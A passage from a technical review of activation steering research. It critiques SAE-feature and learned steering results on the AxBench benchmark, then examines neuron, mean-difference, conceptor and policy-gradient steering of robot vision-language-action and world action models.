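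Wu and colleagues added each feature's direction, whereas Anthropic had clamped the feature. This difference might be another objection, but they also tested clamping, and it scored only 0.088. This is odd, because clamping an inactive feature should be almost the same as adding its direction. The clamping formula in their appendix leaves out the step that sets weak activations to zero. If their code did the same, clamping would also have cancelled large negative values, and so pushed the model hard even at low settings. That would fit their observation that low clamps acted much like high ones.

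Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue for choosing features by their effect on the output. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. Few features do both strongly. An early-layer feature responds to the word "primary", but raising it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later-layer feature barely responds to "hair" but makes the model write about hair.

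To find output features, they list the 20 tokens that a feature most directly promotes. They then run the model on "In my experience," with the feature raised to a high value, and take whichever of the 20 now ranks highest in the model's predictions. With its rank r, its probability p and a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. This takes one run of the model and no labelled examples.

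They then removed features with low output scores and tested the rest on Gemma-2-9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun with no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference, original AxBench result | 0.322 | 0.158 |
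| ReFT-r1, original AxBench result | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it came before they applied the filter. The filter multiplied the score from their own rerun by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

The rerun differed from the original in ways that could raise every score. It used a different judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions. It also averaged each rating over five answers before taking the harmonic mean, while Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaged. Suppose one answer gets ratings of 2, 2 and 2, and another leaves out the concept and gets 0, 2 and 2. The original method scores the answers 2 and 0, which average to 1. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. Because the harmonic mean is concave, averaging first can raise a score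 but never lower it.

The filter also drops concepts whose features fail it, so the 0.546 covers only the remaining concepts, which may be easier for every method. ReFT-r1 and the mean difference were tested on all 500. Scoring them on the remaining concepts with the new judge would show whether good SAE features can compete with them. The results do support using output scores to help sort SAE features, at least at layer 20.

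### Better labels, easier concepts or better tuning?

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) kept the SAE but replaced the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag each post by topic. They checked how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. They ignored rare tags, removed features with a low output score, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum. They then clamped these features in two layers of Gemma-2-9B and judged the answers with the AxBench ratings.

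On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. With the "alcohol" feature clamped, for example, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead used 100 random features with their original labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so their set-up alone doesn't explain the improvement.

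Some of the gain comes from easier concepts. "Baseball" is a simpler request than "references to rental services and associated equipment", and prompting also scored higher with the new labels. A prompt doesn't depend on the SAE, so its improvement must come from the concepts or from how the judge understands them. The features' score on the new concepts matched LoRA's score on the old ones, but LoRA would probably have improved with the new concepts too, so the tie is less impressive than it looks.

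With the original labels, prompting had a clear lead in the concept rating alone, but most of that lead disappeared with the new labels. The features therefore gained more than the prompts did, so easier concepts don't explain all of the improvement.

Part of that extra gain comes from choosing better features, whatever their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the features their method selected still steered better than random ones after the original labels were restored. This held even without the output score, which had only a modest effect in their tests. Comparing the same features under old and new labels, then subtracting prompting's improvement, would come closest to isolating the effect of better labels.

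Individual tuning explains less than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. According to the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept separately, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features. The real difference is smaller. Jørgensen and Hansen had 15 instructions for each choice instead of five, so they had a better chance of finding the right value. That could matter, because features need different strengths. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the strength a feature needs can be partly predicted from how close the SAE's other directions are to its own. On Qwen3-8B, this closeness predicted only whether a feature could steer at all.

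The 50 best pairs from each forum show that an SAE contains some features that steer well under a simple label, but not that it contains one for whatever concept a user asks for, which is what AxBench tests. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs. Neither reply tested a mean difference on its own selection of concepts, so neither shows that a good SAE feature steers better than a mean difference.

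Jørgensen and Hansen also list cases where the judge seems too strict. A feature for ornithology turned a biography of Walt Disney into the life of a "mousey-looking bird" raised among finches, and the judge gave it zero for the concept. Errors like this lower every method's scores, but they may hurt vectors more than prompts, since vectors more often express a concept in odd ways.

### Beating prompts, and at what price

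Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, report the first learned steering method that consistently beats prompting on AxBench. Their method, FLAS, trains one network on 16,000 concepts. The network reads a description of the concept and moves each token's activations in N small steps:

h → h + (T/N) v(h, t, c)

Here v is the network's output, c is the description, t is the time reached so far and T sets the strength. In FLAS, v depends on the activations as well as c, so the edit varies from token to token and can change direction as t increases. If v depended only on c, the edit would add a fixed vector.

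On concepts that were not in its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 in the 2B model, against 0.762 for prompting. In the 9B model the lead was tiny, 1.113 against 1.091. The steps seem less important than one would expect from the name "flow", because a version with a single step still scored 0.837 in the smaller model. When Jin and colleagues cut the connection that carries the description, the score fell to 0.109. The original probe vector scored 0.091 at the same layer, so it did no better than an edit made without any information about the concept.

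FLAS has nearly 100 million trained parameters in the smaller model and needed more than 1,900 training concepts to outperform prompting. Its results are better evidence that activations can be steered well than that any fixed vector can steer them well.

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the same 500 concepts and measured a much wider set of side effects. Besides relevance and fluency, they measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. Some steering methods added the concept more strongly than prompting did, but in both models all of those methods had larger side effects overall. That conclusion depends on giving eleven measures equal weight, and a user who cares about only one might choose differently.

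Their training data also addresses the complaint about unmatched examples. Each concept has 72 pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without, and the same model wrote both. In the test below, on up to 50 concepts in the 2B model, the mean difference raised the overall score by at least 0.1, but the probe vector didn't. So the poorly matched examples in the original data can't fully explain the probe's failure. However, Yang and colleagues used one strength per method in this test, which would lower the score of a vector whose best strength varies a lot between concepts.

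They built the vectors from English text and tested them on instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish:

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
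| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 66% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |

A-PSR is a trained method that edits every layer and varies the strength of the edit from token to token. In English, FLAS added slightly more of the concept than prompting but lost six times as much relevance. FLAS looks worse here than in its original results, perhaps partly because a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the prompts this time.

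The mean difference added as much of the concept in the other languages as in English, but it did more damage to the output, which measuring the concept alone would not have shown. The loss of relevance more than doubled, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

Subtraction has an advantage when data is scarce. In the 9B model, the mean difference kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few training examples, while ReFT-r1, A-PSR and FLAS needed many more to approach their full effect.

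## Robot policies

Researchers can measure the side effects of steering a robot directly by checking whether it still finishes its task. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that already connects pictures with words and train it to imitate recorded robot movements. Many of these models output movements as special tokens, much as a chat model outputs text. World action models, which developers build on video diffusion models, also predict the next camera images.

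### Neurons that promote "fast" and "low"

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) chose neurons by the words they promote. To find those words, they multiplied each MLP neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the model's last activations into token scores. In the model π0, neurons had recognizable word patterns about as often after training on robot movements as before. To steer the model, they grouped neurons that promote the same word and clamped them all to one value.

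The first test used OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, in simulation on ten long tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 10 runs per task for each setting. On average, the arm moved 27.7% further with "fast" neurons clamped than with "slow" ones. This compares the two edits with each other, so it doesn't show how much either changed the unedited robot's movement. "Up" neurons from the later half of the layers moved the arm nearly as far as "up" neurons from all layers, while those from the earlier half had almost no effect.

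For the physical test, the team fine-tuned π0-FAST on recordings of a UR5 robot arm. In 75 recordings the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at various heights, and in 120 it put a toy seal on a plate at various speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. The team then clamped six neurons to 10 and ran each version 10 times. Clamping the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and clamping the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements, but the results for "high" and "fast" were much like those with no edit. Clamping six random neurons had little effect, and adding the corresponding word to the instruction worked less well than clamping.

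In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unedited model's movements, while the team calculated what each steered model would have done at the same moment. The test therefore shows that the edit shortens the next movement, but it did not measure whether a slowed robot would still get the seal onto the plate.

The promoted words may also explain some of the failures. Two of the six "fast" neurons promoted "risk" instead, and one of the "high" neurons also promoted "low". Häon and colleagues suggest another reason: the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast.

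### What a fixed value costs

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how this kind of edit affects OpenVLA's success at its tasks. They also tried adjusting the clamp while the robot moves. At each step, a controller calculates the error e, the gap between the arm's height or speed and a target, and sets the neurons to

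αₜ = K₁eₜ + K₂(e₀ + … + eₜ) + K₃(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The terms respond to the present error, its accumulated total and its latest change. A second controller learned its values by trial and error, with a reward for steering and for finishing the task. These are the average success rates over four groups of LIBERO tasks:

| Value of the chosen neurons | Steering height | Steering speed |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 71.4% | 71.4% |
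| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| Set by the error formula | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Set by the trained controller | 73.9% | 76.1% |

The controllers look much better than a high fixed value, but they barely steered the arm. With the error formula, the arm's average height stayed within half a centimetre of the unedited robot's in all four groups. The fixed value of 20 lowered the average height in every group instead of raising it, so that edit mostly failed, and it also made the robot perform much worse.

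Steering worked better on simulated pick-and-place tasks from another collection, BridgeData V2. Fixing the neurons at 20 raised the arm's average speed from 16.9 to 25.2 cm/s but cut the success rate from 40% to 14.9%. The trained controller averaged 21.4 cm/s with a 48.9% success rate. Some of that success may come from the controller's training rather than from gentler steering, because it is trained separately on each task and rewarded for finishing.

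### Subtracting a disturbed scene from a clean one

In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) used difference vectors to help robots cope with disturbances. They turned the camera, moved the gripper's starting position or added random noise to the camera images. For noise and camera changes, they computed a mean-difference vector d by subtracting the activations for disturbed scenes from those for clean versions of the same scenes. They computed a separate d for each layer and denoising step, multiplied it by a constant γ and added it to the activations there.

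A constant γ can overshoot because it doesn't adjust to the size of the disturbance's effect at that moment. Suppose clean activations sit at 1 along d. Adding 0.5 moves an activation at 0 closer to 1, but moves one at 0.8 to 1.3, which is farther from 1 than where it started. In the model Cosmos-Policy, the edit raised average success on noisy images from 27% to 67% at γ = 0.1, but success was only 33% at γ = 0.15 and 0% at γ = 0.2. The useful range may be this narrow because the additions at 28 successive layers accumulate in the running sum.

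The feedback version first measures the activation's position along the direction, and then corrects a share of the remaining error:

correction = K (target − v · z) v

Here z is the activation reduced to 64 dimensions and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If K were 0.5 and the target 1, the edit would move a value of 0 to 0.5, 0.8 to 0.9, and 1.4 to 1.2. In practice each layer has its own matrix K. Hong and colleagues calculate these matrices from a linear approximation of how each layer changes its input, balancing the remaining error against the size of the correction.

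| Model and disturbance | No edit | Constant strength | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera turned | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper moved | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper moved | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera turned | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
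| LingBot-VA, gripper moved | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The Cosmos-Policy figures come from 30 trials on each of five tasks and have standard errors of about 4 points. The 67.3% for constant strength is the best result from the sweep over γ on those same tasks, so it probably overstates what a user would get without tuning.

The vectors transferred to other tasks. Each vector came from one task, and the averages here cover four new tasks. For image noise, the average rose from 24% without an edit to 65% with constant strength and 55% with feedback. For the camera, it rose from 49% without an edit to 51% with constant strength and 59% with feedback. But the team had grouped tasks whose activations responded similarly to the disturbance, so these vectors may not work on an arbitrary new task. The type of disturbance also stayed the same.

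The camera vector also came from paired clean and disturbed scenes but hardly helped at constant strength, so pairing alone didn't guarantee success. One possible reason is that turning the camera, unlike adding noise, moves each object in the picture by an amount that depends on the scene, which a single averaged vector can't reverse.

Few interventions worked in LingBot-VA, where a linear classifier had trouble separating clean from disturbed activations. Across models and tasks, gains tended to be larger where the classifier separated them better. However, the test averaged activations over token positions, which could hide useful differences. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five models in which such averaging destroyed information the robot needs to act.

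### Successful runs against failed ones

For the gripper, many disturbed runs succeeded anyway, so Hong and colleagues contrasted successful runs with failed ones. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole method on this contrast. They recorded 15 runs per task and compared a mean-difference vector, built as in Contrastive Activation Addition, with an edit based on matrices called conceptors.

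A conceptor describes the directions in which a set of activations varies. If R is the covariance matrix of the set and k is a positive constant, then

C = R (R + kI)⁻¹

A direction with variance λ keeps a share λ/(λ + k) of its size, so high-variance directions pass through and others shrink. The method then combines the conceptors for success and failure. For a direction that they keep at shares s and f, the combined share is

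1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1)

With s = 0.9, this is 0.82 if f is 0.1, but only 0.10 if f is 0.9. The combined matrix C therefore favours directions in which only the successful runs vary. The edit is

h → (1 − β)h + βCh

with β usually 0.1 or 0.3.

The two methods use different information. Each conceptor subtracts its own set's average before measuring variance, so it discards the difference between the averages, which is all that the mean-difference vector contains. The combined matrix keeps only about 1% of the layer's dimensions, so with β = 0.1 most of the edit consists of shrinking the activations by nearly 10%. Miao and colleagues therefore ran a useful control, a matrix that shrinks activations by the same amounts but along random directions:

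| Policy and tasks | No edit | Mean difference | Conceptor | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 10 LIBERO tasks | 43% | 47% | 76% | – |
| π0.5, 26 MetaWorld tasks | 58% | 68% | 80% | 55% |
| π0.5, 7 RoboCasa tasks | 40% | 42% | 55% | – |
| GR00T N1.5, 7 RoboCasa tasks | 59% | 62% | 75% | 58% |
| Diffusion Policy, 7 RoboCasa tasks | 32% | 36% | 45% | – |

The conceptor beat the mean difference in every row. On average, the random matrix did no better than no edit, but it had large effects on individual tasks. It reached 61% on the ten MetaWorld tasks for which it has individual scores, compared with 36% for no edit and 50% for the mean difference. Shrinking activations in almost any direction seems to help on some hard tasks and hurt on easier ones.

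The gains may also be inflated. Miao and colleagues report choosing the settings on 15 runs per task and testing them on 30 new ones. But in the table with the random control, they repeat the main GR00T scores and describe them as the best of a sweep with 15 runs per setting. If a task's true success rate were 57% and none of nine settings had any effect, the best of nine independent 15-run scores would still average about 76%. Picking the best score can't explain all of the gains, because the random matrix apparently had a sweep too and gained nothing overall.

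On a physical robot, the conceptor raised π0.5's success rate by an average of about 40 percentage points across three tasks with 15 trials each: opening a drawer, closing a microwave and putting a toy duck in a cabinet. The physical trials did not include the mean difference.

RoboCasa is the best test of how policies handle new scenes, because it changes the kitchen, objects, textures and lighting in every run. The team improved fully trained policies on RoboCasa, whereas for LIBERO and MetaWorld it used early training checkpoints that still failed often.

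The evidence for transfer between tasks is weaker. Miao and colleagues applied conceptors from one task to another and found that gains were larger when the two tasks' failures varied along similar directions (correlations of 0.30 in LIBERO and 0.49 in RoboCasa). But some of the reported gains are impossible given the main results. One task with an unedited success rate of 80% is reported to have gained 67 points, so the transfer test must either use a different baseline or contain an error.

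### What the contrast between outcomes isolates

Successful and failed runs can differ in where the objects started, how long the run lasted and what happened after a mistake. If a robot usually drops mugs that start on the left, the mean difference includes "mug on the right" and "mug in the gripper", and adding either won't teach the robot a better grasp. This could be why Hong and colleagues' gripper vector added only 2 points at constant strength.

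The extreme case is the two-route gridworld of Poupart and colleagues, where the activations at the fork are the same whichever way the agent goes. They tested the conceptor edit there too. Steering towards the upper route raised its probability from 0.43 to 0.49, but steering towards the lower route lowered its probability from 0.57 to 0.51. Both edits made the choice nearly even, as one would expect if the edit mainly shrank the activations and made the agent less decisive.

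The robot policies are a less extreme case because many start each movement from random noise. Two runs can therefore have different activations for the same image, and the difference might contain the cause of a failure. Researchers could test this by starting pairs of runs from the same scene with different noise and comparing only the activations from before the runs diverge.

Policy Gradient Steering, the method that worked in the gridworld, avoids the problem by using the actions themselves:

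v = average of (Gₜ − b) ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Gₜ is the reward from step t onwards, and b is a typical reward. The gradient gives the change in activations h that would make action aₜ more likely after observation oₜ. Suppose the agent has only two moves at the fork, up with probability 0.43 and down with probability 0.57. With respect to the two moves' raw scores, the gradient is (0.57, −0.57) for going up and (−0.43, 0.43) for going down. These gradients point in opposite directions, so rewarding one move pushes the agent the same way as penalizing the other.

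One recorded run per route shifted the agent's choice as much as the larger set of runs had. The mean difference and K-Steer, the classifier-based method, still had little effect.

Poupart and colleagues also steered a simulated football team towards passing. Completed passes rose from 6.0 to 29.8 per match, compared with 5.6 under a random vector. Vectors made from matches against one opponent also increased passing against other opponents. The football tests didn't include a mean difference, and none of the experiments used a robot. On a robot, a reward for each completed stage of a task could show which movements helped, even in a run that failed.
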